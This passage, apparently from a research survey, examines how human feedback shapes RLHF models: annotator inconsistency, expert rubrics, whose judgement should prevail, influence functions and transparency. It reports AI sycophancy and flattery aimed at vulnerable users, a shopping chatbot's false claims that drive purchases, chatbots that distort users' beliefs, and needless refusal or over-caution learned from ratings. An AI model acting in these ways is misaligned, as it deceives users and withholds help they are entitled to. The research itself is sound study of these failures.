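Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether ratings reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

| Kind of response | How it arises | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no opinion but must answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
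| Constructed preference | She forms an opinion on the spot, based on what she happens to notice | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | She misreads the task, or its design distorts her answer | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | She has a view, which may be strong or weak | Use it for training |

They propose four tests of consistency. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, change the order of the items, or compare a person's answers to several items about the same value. These tests would not reveal that one annotator consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting.

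Researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which someone rated the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. These proportions cover only ratings that changed, so they do not mean that most annotators have no real preferences.

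For the *PluriHarms* dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but were worded differently. A person's two scores for a pair differed by no more than 15 points in 71% of cases, but by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to one request to sabotage a nuclear reactor and 0 to another.

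Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. This result used a different measure of inconsistency:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a harm theme / variance expected from random groups of that person's ratings

The measure can penalise careful judgement. If someone rates five privacy-related requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, she may be inconsistent, or the requests may range from deleting her own data to tracking a stranger. Li and colleagues chose prompts that ran from harmless to clearly harmful, so a thoughtful person's ratings should vary within a theme.

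The 18.6% figure also seems to combine two comparisons. In simulations with panels of five, the majority judgement changed for 17 prompts when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. These 28 changes equal 18.7% of the 150 prompts, but removing the less consistent half would account for only 17 of them, or 11% of the prompts. Most of the prompts were deliberately borderline, so ordinary data would probably show fewer changes.

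Removing inconsistent annotators could also remove legitimate views. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so keeping only their ratings would raise the average harm rating. Age, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, which suggests this filter would not remove any one demographic group. It would still remove many people who find borderline requests acceptable, and a chatbot trained on the remaining ratings might refuse more of those requests.

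Repeating items would be a fairer check, because an annotator who gives the same lenient rating twice would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

### What annotators believe about the model

An annotator's rating can also depend on what she thinks the model can do. For example, she might rate two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along a cliff and a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but much worse if it sometimes swerves.

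*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) tested this with videos of simulated driving. One group first watched a car drive well, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously.

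People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would have the more cautious preferences about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video. The researchers recruited 259 people but analysed data from only 138, and used only the answers that participants were extremely confident about.

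A rater with accurate beliefs about an agent does not always train it better. In a simulated grid with cliffs, an agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.4 when the simulated rater accounted for this and −8.5 when the rater assumed the agent had perfect control. When the agent moved at random only 10% of the time, it scored 1.5 when the rater accounted for this and 3.1 when the rater assumed perfect control.

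Similar beliefs could affect how people rate chatbots, though the study did not involve them. An annotator who thinks a chatbot often invents facts might prefer a hedged answer to a direct one, even when both are correct. If the next version is more reliable, her ratings could make it needlessly cautious. Developers could tell annotators about a model's known limits or show them examples from its latest version.

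### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator who has little time for a difficult task can paste it into a chatbot and copy the result. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of the workers they asked to summarise abstracts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a language model. The experiment was small and is now old, and it tested writing rather than choosing between answers. There seems to be no comparable current estimate for the people who rate the leading models.

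Suppose 55% of people would prefer answer A, but a chatbot picks A 90% of the time. If 30% of annotators copy the chatbot's choice, A's share rises to 65.5%. The developer would believe that all the choices it paid for were human preferences, although 30% came from the chatbot.

Checks that reward agreement among annotators could make this worse. If each choice in the example is independent, annotators who copy the chatbot agree with a random colleague 62% of the time, compared with 52% for those who judge for themselves, so the copiers would look more reliable. Test items would catch them only if the chatbot often got those items wrong.

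### From quick ratings to expert checklists

Developers increasingly pay professionals to define good work instead of asking crowd workers for quick ratings. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) explains that training on ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable for much real work. AI companies have therefore paid experts billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for judging work that programs cannot check, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement.

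Mercor, a company that recruits these experts, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. They can be much better qualified than earlier annotators, but their work may be no more secure. One worker, whom the article calls Katya, had lost much of her content marketing work to AI. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria. Each task took hours, which allowed more thought than a ten-minute rating. The workers did not know which company's model they were training, and Mercor required them to install monitoring software.

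The project paused two days after Katya started and was cancelled a few days later. Mercor then offered her another job on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. The new job was to rate real conversations, many of which seemed to be from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. One criterion was whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate, and a tired content marketer might judge that differently from a nervous learner.

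Pay for expert work also varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs bases on its own data, showed advertised rates from $24 to $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026. Companies offering such different rates may attract people with different levels of skill, although a high rate does not guarantee good criteria.

An expert's criterion can affect far more answers than a single rating can, because a grading model can apply it thousands of times. Suppose a lawyer writes that a good answer about eviction must cover every exception in the law. Such an answer may suit another lawyer, but a tenant might only need to know whether she has to leave by Friday. If the developer lets a tenants' adviser see the written criterion, she at least has something specific to challenge.

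## When should an intermediary's judgement outweigh the end user's?

The lawyer and the tenant may both be judging the eviction answer sensibly, but for different purposes. A developer has to decide what its feedback is for before correcting it, because the purpose determines whose judgements to include.

### What are annotators for?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for annotators. In the extension model, they apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the evidence model, they give the designers evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive. In the authority model, they make the decision themselves, like a jury, and the developer has reason to comply even when it disagrees.

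Each role calls for different people, questions and ways of treating disagreement:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Someone has misread the policy, or the policy is unclear |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | At least one person is wrong |
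| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Would most people find this offensive? | Views differ, and the developer should record the split |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the chatbot be allowed to say this? | People want different things, and the group needs a fair way to decide |

For a factual question, adding more people helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If five people judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

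10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five people judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask one person. This is a good reason to recruit experts for hard factual questions, but it doesn't apply to how much risk a chatbot should let people take, because no fact settles that.

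The way OpenAI screened annotators for InstructGPT suited its stated purpose of aligning the model with its own researchers' preferences. But in its instructions, OpenAI asked for helpful, truthful and harmless answers without explaining whose standard to use. As Coyne points out, annotators could not tell whether to apply company policy, their own views or the community's.

A worse inconsistency arises when a developer describes a panel as representative and then removes the people who disagree with it. Suppose 60 people on a panel of 100 think a chatbot should refuse to discuss a certain drug, and 40 think it should answer. The developer, which favours refusing, drops 30 of the 40 for failing its test questions. Support for refusing rises from 60% to 86%, though nobody has changed their mind. The developer can then present its own policy as the public's decision and appear to share responsibility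 for any harm. Repeating some questions would be a fairer way to catch careless annotators.

### The case for intermediaries

People often cannot tell whether a medical answer is right. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, ran three experiments with 300 laypeople in total. Physicians had marked some of the AI answers as less accurate, but participants rated these about as highly as doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. The AI model is now old, and the doctors' answers came from an online forum and were slightly harder to understand. Still, the result shows that a patient's high rating is weak evidence that an answer is safe.

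An answer can also be harmful without containing a factual error. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. They looked for replies that endorsed the poster's interpretation of events, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame. When two clinically trained raters both found endorsement, a majority of lay raters noticed it in only 60% of cases. Lay raters also found replies from a "friend" persona about as helpful as those from a "therapist" persona, although the friend endorsed more and offered fewer alternative interpretations.

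That 60% is 18 of 30 cases. The trained raters agreed only weakly about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. Endorsement can also be appropriate, since the other person may be to blame. The experiment is better evidence that laypeople overlook this behaviour than that the behaviour harms anyone.

Ratings given in the moment can also miss long-term harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, or in which users handed over personal decisions, received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that many of them regretted, but it stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs, probably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Severe risks of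 this kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

Some of these conversations could also harm people who took no part in them. When users asked Claude to judge their partners, it confidently described some partners as toxic or narcissistic, and those partners had no chance to rate the answers. An intermediary can at least ask whether the chatbot has heard only one side. Intermediaries may also notice a problem before users do, as OpenAI's expert testers partly did with the sycophantic update.

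### The case for end users

An intermediary has to guess what the end user is trying to achieve, and usually loses nothing by guessing wrong. Experts also have blind spots. Radiologists' grades did not capture sources of knee pain that a model trained on patients' own reports could find, and hotline workers who all agree may share a prejudice. Coyne adds that people in a situation can often foresee harms that outsiders would miss, so a panel looking for harms needs a wide range of members, even if its makeup does not match the population's.

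Laypeople are also better at spotting bad medical advice than the earlier experiments suggest. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers, five of which contained wrong advice. Depending on the answer, 11–36% of participants thought the wrong ones were accurate, compared with 62–87% for the correct ones. More people judged each answer correctly than incorrectly, so a simple vote would have sorted all 15 correctly.

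The researchers decided which answers were accurate without asking a clinician. They also had an AI tool write the wrong answers deliberately, so real mistakes may be subtler. The vote was closest on a headache with visual disturbance, where 48 people rejected the wrong advice and 41 accepted it. Pooled patient ratings could still teach a model to avoid such an answer, even though many individual patients would have believed it.

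Autonomy is another reason to defer to the end user. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own can disempower the user, even when it is meant to help. An annotator who marks down an answer because she would have made a different choice can have the same effect. An expert may know more about the likely consequences of a decision without knowing how much each one matters to the person making it.

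### A medical chatbot with three judges

Suppose a clinic pays for a chatbot that answers patients' questions between appointments. A roofer writes that she started taking blood-pressure tablets last week, gets dizzy when she stands up, and wants to stop. The chatbot could tell her that stopping is fine. It could explain every possible cause and tell her to come in today. Or it could ask about her dose, any fainting and whether dizziness is dangerous in her work, and explain when she should get help.

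A patient might give one AI answer a thumbs-up because she hoped to hear it. A doctor might prefer another because it is thorough, and the clinic might prefer whichever leads to the fewest appointments. If the developer asked each of them for a single overall rating, it could not tell whether a low score meant that the answer was wrong, confusing, expensive or merely unwelcome.

Coyne's recommendation is to separate the questions and choose suitable judges for each. For this chatbot, a sensible division would be:

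| Question | Whose judgement should prevail |
|---|---|
| Is it safe to stop this medicine suddenly? | Doctors and pharmacists |
| Do these symptoms need attention today? | Doctors, checked against what later happened to similar patients |
| Can patients understand and follow the answer? | Patients |
| If both options are medically reasonable, is the dizziness worth putting up with? | The roofer herself |
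| How should the clinic share out its appointments? | The clinic, under a rule that patients can see and challenge |

The clinic has good reason to influence the answers, because an unnecessary appointment for one patient delays another who is not in the conversation. It also has a conflict of interest. If it saves money on each avoided visit, it has a reason to favour answers that keep people at home, and if it earns money from each visit, it has a reason to favour answers that bring them in. It should therefore set its appointment rules openly and have no say in whether a symptom is urgent.

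Doctors and patients can also judge the same answers differently. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten laypeople to judge three chatbots' answers to 30 medical questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. But the ChatGPT answers that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The groups were tiny, but the result illustrates why asking only doctors would be a mistake, since a patient who misunderstands a correct answer may still take the wrong dose.

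Even if the questions are asked separately, the results still have to be combined. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 2 out of 10 for accuracy and 10 for clarity, while a safe one scores 7 for accuracy and 4 for clarity. The dangerous answer has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. It would be better to discard any answer that doctors consider unsafe and then use patients' ratings to choose among the rest.

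### What users click, say and endorse

Even if users replaced annotators, developers would still have to decide what is in users' interest, because one person's judgements can conflict. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes the preferences people reveal through their behaviour from those they would have under ideal conditions, and both from their interests. A chatbot developer must similarly choose between what users click, what they say they want, and what they endorse on reflection.

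In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users rated AI answers to mental health questions above therapists' answers, yet 76% said they would rather take such questions to a human therapist. They may have wanted someone who would remember them or take responsibility for the advice, which a comparison of two written answers doesn't measure.

People's reactions can also change with experience. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots that were more or less eager to form a relationship, and participants talked to them every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots more engaging than the others by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The relationship-seeking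 chatbots were no more helpful, and people felt sadder when those conversations ended. A month of use brought no measurable benefit to participants' mental or social health.

This result complicates Coyne's recommendation to leave a chatbot's tone mainly to its designers. He argues that there is no correct tone and that the product belongs to them. Leaving it to them is reasonable when the choice is between formal and informal wording, but users also have a stake if a warm tone makes them more attached without making them better off.

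One way to collect more considered judgements is to ask people after they know what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. If a customer needs an 8K television and none is available, a false claim that leads to a purchase scores −1, while an honest answer that leads to no purchase scores 0.

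Training on ratings given straight after the conversation made simulated customers more satisfied but lowered their average purchase score below zero. When customers saw a simulated outcome before rating, training raised both satisfaction and the purchase score. Liang and colleagues also report gains in a study with real people. Showing outcomes first weakens the case for intermediaries, because the same user can judge better once she knows the outcome. But some outcomes are hard to learn. A shopper can easily check a television's resolution, but a patient may never learn that a different answer would have prevented her stroke.

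The value of reflection also depends on the user's information. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs in conversations with Claude continued to hold them. They needed someone else to tell them what was wrong, because asking them to reflect might only have produced a more confident endorsement.

### Can personalisation avoid the choice?

If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a developer could give each group what it prefers. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a model trained on everyone's combined preferences fits nobody particularly well. A personalised system could store a short profile of each user, or train a few additional parameters for each one while sharing the rest of the model. The argument for personalisation is strong for matters such as length, tone and technical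 detail, because giving one person short answers doesn't harm anyone else.

But a personalised system learns least about the people who use it least. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, a heavy user left one rating a week and a light user left one every 40 weeks. Suppose the system starts each user's profile from the pooled ratings and gives the pool as much weight as ten of the user's own ratings. After a year, the heavy user's own ratings make up 84% of her profile, while the light user's make up 12% of his. The other 88% of his profile comes from a pool in which heavy users supplied 82% of the ratings.

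Gârbacea acknowledges the problem of new users but thinks it can be solved, for example by asking them a few well-chosen questions. That should work for preferences people can easily state, such as wanting shorter answers. It is less promising for someone who opens a chatbot twice a year and doesn't know which kinds of mistakes to worry about. More information about a user may also not make her more satisfied. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the chatbot access to participants' earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. But remembering past chats is only one form of personalisation, and the researchers did not train a separate model for each person.

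A personalised system that relies on thumbs-up ratings may also learn to give the most flattery to the people most easily influenced by it, much as the chatbot trained on simulated users learned to target the vulnerable 2%. To prevent this, Gârbacea proposes letting tone and format vary freely but requiring safeguards for value-laden or emotionally charged subjects. Factual accuracy, safety and anything that could harm other people would follow the same rules for everyone.

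Someone still has to write those rules. Suppose a patient who recently had a seizure asks whether she can drive to work, and hopes the answer is yes. Other people on the road share the risk, and her profile doesn't show how much of it they would accept. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. Doctors could estimate the chance of another seizure at the wheel, but they aren't trained to judge how much danger one person may impose on others. The chatbot should follow the legal limit if there is one. Otherwise, a panel with real authority would be a better source of the rule than either doctors or patients alone, provided that it includes people who have seizures and people who share the road with them.

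## How can one trace a model's behaviour to the people whose feedback caused it?

Suppose the clinic's chatbot starts telling dizzy patients not to worry. Its developer would want to know whether this behaviour came from patients' thumbs-up, from doctors' ratings, or from text the model had learned from before anyone rated its answers. How far the developer can trace the behaviour depends on whether it can examine the preference data, the reward model, or a record of who gave each rating, none of which outsiders usually have.

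### Finding what the preference data reward

With only the preference data, a developer can look for differences between the answers people chose and the ones they rejected. It could test obvious candidates such as length, but it would miss anything it had not thought of. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the differences automatically:

1. For each pair of answers, an AI model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program subtracts one list from the other.
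2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. This limit pushes each feature towards a distinct, recurring difference, such as one answer using emojis.
3. Another AI model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. The researchers keep the description only if it also fits the feature's values on other pairs.
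4. A regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices.

The regression has the form

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

where σ is the S-shaped function that reward models use. The number β shows how strongly people favoured or avoided the feature, after allowing for length.

The method recovers much of what a reward model can learn from the same data. It predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model. AUC measures how well a score separates two kinds of item, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. When annotators explained their choices in writing, one of the pair's active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

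Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the features they found:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Anthropic's public dataset | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
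| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Arena's voters penalised refusals, while Anthropic's annotators penalised answers to requests the model should have refused. This difference may reflect what each group was asked to do rather than its values, since Anthropic collected some of its comparisons specifically to judge harmfulness, whereas Arena lets visitors vote for whatever they like. Whatever the cause, a developer that mixes the two datasets would train on contradictory choices.

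The researchers then found the pairs in the Arena data in which the refusal feature was strongest, typically a justified refusal next to an unsafe answer, and reversed up to 1,000 of the votes so that the refusal won. They trained a small reward model on the original data and on the edited data. On a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, the model's accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed about the same.

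This is good evidence that the votes against refusals had made the reward model unsafe, because nothing else in the data changed. But the edited model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the reversed votes record choices that no visitor made. Overruling voters is easy to defend when they have rewarded instructions for a crime, but it would be harder if the developer merely disliked the jokes they preferred.

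The same edit shows how much these votes affect public rankings. When the researchers recalculated Arena scores with the reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, which would raise its chance of beating an evenly matched rival from 50% to 66% if the rival's score stayed the same.

A feature's description can also mislead. When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that the answers had mentioned sustainability where it was irrelevant. The result may not mean that Community Alignment's annotators didn't care about the environment, especially since three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could still learn to give lower scores to answers that mention sustainability even when it is relevant, such as when someone asks how to insulate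 a house.

### Estimating the effect of a single label

The regression describes people's choices, but a reward model may learn some of them more thoroughly than others. A developer that also has the reward model can estimate how each label changed it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, do this with a technique from statistics. The developer first assembles a check set, a small collection of comparisons whose labels it trusts. The influence of a training label is the rate at which the reward model's error on the check set would rise if that label counted slightly more:

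influence of label i = −∇L · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's error on label i and L is its error on the check set. The gradient ∇ gives the change in an error as each of the model's parameters increases. The Hessian H measures how sharply the training error curves, which determines how far the parameters move when one label gains weight. A label with positive influence makes the model worse on the check set. Removing one of n labels changes the check error by roughly −influence / n.

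Suppose a toy reward model has a single parameter, the number of points it gives for length. Increasing this number raises the check error at a rate of 0.3 but lowers the error on one label at a rate of 0.5. If H is 0.25, the label's influence is −0.3 × (1 / 0.25) × (−0.5) = 0.6. With 15,000 labels, removing this one would lower the check error by only 0.00004, while removing 1,000 like it would lower the error by about 0.04. An annotator's labels can therefore have a large combined effect even if each has little effect by itself.

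Min and colleagues trained a reward model with 42 million adjustable parameters, so the gradient for each label took up 160 megabytes. They compressed each gradient to 256 kilobytes, which let them process 100,000 labels in about 11 hours.

To test whether the method could find biased labels, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset and flipped some of the labels. In one version, they flipped 6.6% to favour the longer answer, and in another, 4.2% to favour the more sycophantic answer. The check sets contained short, helpful answers for the first test and helpful answers without flattery for the second.

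The method reached an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, while other scoring methods reached about 0.6. An AUC of 0.80 means that a planted error had a higher influence than an untouched label 80% of the time. When errors are rare, though, most of the labels the method flags can still be false alarms. At this AUC, a threshold that catches 80% of the planted length errors might also wrongly flag roughly 35% of the other labels. That would be about 5,700 flagged labels in total, of which only one in seven would be a planted error.

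Planted errors also make the test easier. The researchers chose which bias to plant and built a check set to find it, but a developer looking for an unknown bias wouldn't know what to put in one. With a check set from a different dataset, the AUC for length fell to 0.62. Real annotators also rarely follow a rule as simple as choosing the longer answer.

A smaller test on the original labels is more convincing. People checked the 100 labels that the method rated most harmful for length and judged 47 wrong, compared with 13 of 100 labels picked at random. They judged 38 of the flagged labels correct, so deleting every flagged label would also remove many correct ones.

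The check set also determines whose labels look harmful. With a check set written by doctors, the clinic's method would flag patients' ratings that rewarded false reassurance, and with one written by patients, it might flag doctors' ratings that rewarded answers too technical to follow. Min and colleagues simulated a similar case, with an expert who labelled a few hundred comparisons and a non-expert who labelled thousands. They used influence scores to adjust how the non-expert weighed qualities such as correctness and brevity, which raised the two labellers' agreement by 15.8%. The simulation assumed that both labellers gave each answer the same score for each quality and differed only in how they weighted the qualities, which seems unlikely for doctors and patients.

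Some biases come from developers' choices about training data rather than from annotators' tastes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models on pairs of right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The correct answers came in a short version, averaging 171 words, and a long one, averaging 477. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was long, while several newer ones were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the correct one was long. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

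### Removing one source at a time

A developer that knows where each rating came from can test a source's influence more directly by training the model once on all the feedback and once without that source, then comparing the two models' answers to the same prompts. The source could be a thumbs-up button, a labelling company or a single prolific annotator. Removing any data can change a model, so the developer should also train a version that leaves out the same number of ratings at random. The source matters if removing it changes the answers more than the random removal does.

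Comparing a model before and after tuning, as Juzek and Ward did with Llama, can trace a habit only to a whole stage of training. Meta's heart experiment came closer to testing each source separately, because one version of the chatbot used no heart score. The comparison showed that hearts had caused the extra goodbyes, but not whether the model had learned them from a few enthusiasts or from thousands of occasional users. There seems to be no published test that removes each source of a commercial chatbot's feedback in turn.

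Removing sources one at a time can miss a bias that several of them share. Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 20% of its answers. Training it without hearts lowers the figure to 18%, as does training it without thumbs-up, so each source appears to add only 2 points. But removing both might lower the figure to 5%, because either source alone is enough to teach most of the flattery. Developers should therefore also remove sources together if those sources are likely to attract the same kind of user.

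Retraining a full chatbot for every source would be expensive, so a developer could start with the reward model, which is cheaper to train, and retrain the chatbot only for sources that make a clear difference. The developer could also add up the influence scores of each annotator's labels to decide whom to test first. The sum would be a rough guide, since the formula describes small changes and one annotator may have supplied thousands of labels.

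Recording who gave each judgement can also show differences between annotators that are lost in an average. The Community Alignment dataset labels each annotator with a code, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how strongly each person favoured each feature of an answer. Annotators disagreed most about whether to use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Lists were far more popular overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

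### A minimal audit

Most of this is impossible if the developer merges the ratings before recording who gave them. A basic audit would need four things:

1. **A source for every item.** The log should record a code for the contributor, the channel, the date and the version of the instructions. For frontline workers, it should also record whether they saw the tool's suggestion before deciding.
2. **The share of feedback from the most active 1% of contributors.** If this is large, the developer should retrain without them and see what changes.
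3. **Results for each group.** The developer should check how often the reward model agrees with different groups of end users on comparisons it has not seen. Repeating a few items would help separate real disagreement from inconsistent answers.
4. **A survey of people who left no feedback.** The developer should ask a random sample of them to compare answers, and put the same comparisons to people who did leave feedback.

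The survey is the only one of these that can show what silent users want, but it works only if most of them reply. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 64.5% of the ratings favoured style A. Suppose a larger service with the same pattern surveys 400 silent users, 280 reply, and 40% of those prefer A. Even if all 120 who didn't reply preferred A, support in the sample would be 58%, so the developer could be fairly sure that the ratings overstated A's popularity among silent users. If only 120 had replied, again with 40% preferring A, support in the sample could be anywhere from 12% to 82%. Paying people to complete a short survey and reminding them once or twice would therefore help more than sending it to thousands of extra users.

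### What developers tell outsiders

Outsiders have to rely on what a model's developer publishes. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis surveyed the documents for six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. He graded each release on ten questions, such as how the developer chose its annotators and whether it filtered their ratings. He found detailed answers only for early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama.

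Xu and colleagues say he found that major developers virtually stopped reporting on annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022. That is right about backgrounds, since only OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2022 papers gave demographics. But in 2023 Meta still described the grammar, reading and judgement tests it gave people who wrote sample answers for Llama 2. By contrast, the reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4 say Anthropic uses several data-work platforms and list the kinds of tasks, but do not describe the workers.

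Chalkidis suggests reasons besides secrecy: newer reports concentrate on what models can do, the methods for collecting human feedback may not have changed much, and AI models now supply much of the data. These are plausible, but none would prevent a company from publishing a one-page table. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), a paper on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, included several such tables. All of Sparrow's annotators lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, 81% were White, and 37% were aged 25 to 34. The tables show whose views are missing, but not how many ratings each person gave.

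*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Three of these concern data that people create for training: its main sources, the instructions that workers received, and the workers' pay, location and protections. They belong to a group of 34 about the resources that go into a model, on which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 and IBM scored 34. IBM's score shows that full disclosure on these items is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to businesses. Even a perfect score would not reveal what share of the feedback came from the most active contributors, because the index does not cover this.

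Companies' average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of the drop reflects stricter questions, but companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's web summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Academic papers also leave out a lot about how annotation was done. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) used an AI model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90% of the tasks, but mentioned any training for only 19% and released the guidelines for 34%. Papers that used people to evaluate a model gave less detail than papers that built a dataset. The AI model's readings matched the researchers' agreed answers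 about as often as two human readers matched each other, so the broad pattern is probably right even if individual entries are wrong.

### Releasing individual annotations

Xu and colleagues argue that developers should publish each annotator's judgement instead of only the average or the majority choice. Their example is HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers that first gave only the mean of five annotators' scores and later added the individual scores. An answer's mean score is 2 out of 4 if all five annotators give it 2, but also if two give it 0, one gives it 2 and two give it 4. A developer might want to treat these two kinds of answer very differently. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found disagreement in over 30% of HelpSteer2's examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of these cases to plain error.

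Separate scores show that people disagreed, but not whether the unusual ratings came from the same person. To find out, outsiders need a code that links each person's ratings, as in the Community Alignment dataset. They could then remove one annotator's ratings at a time, look for people who contradict themselves, or test whether a few prolific contributors explain a model's behaviour. Developers have a commercial reason not to release this data, because preference data are expensive to collect and competitors could train on them. That reason is weaker for summary figures, such as the share of ratings that came from the most prolific 1% of annotators.

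Privacy is a better reason for caution. Sorting 40 annotators by six age bands, three gender categories and five regions gives 90 possible combinations, and many annotators would be the only person in theirs. A colleague or manager who knew those details could identify them even if codes replaced their names. A long record of ratings on abortion, religion or politics could then reveal opinions that an annotator wouldn't want an employer to see. The risk is greater for ordinary users, because the conversations they rate may describe their health or marriages.

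Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting annotators' backgrounds when the task is subjective, but warn against collecting sensitive details that are unnecessary or unsafe to hold. A developer could publish totals for broad groups and let approved researchers study individual ratings on the developer's computers. Annotators should also be able to withhold personal details without losing work, although the missing data would make comparisons between groups less reliable.

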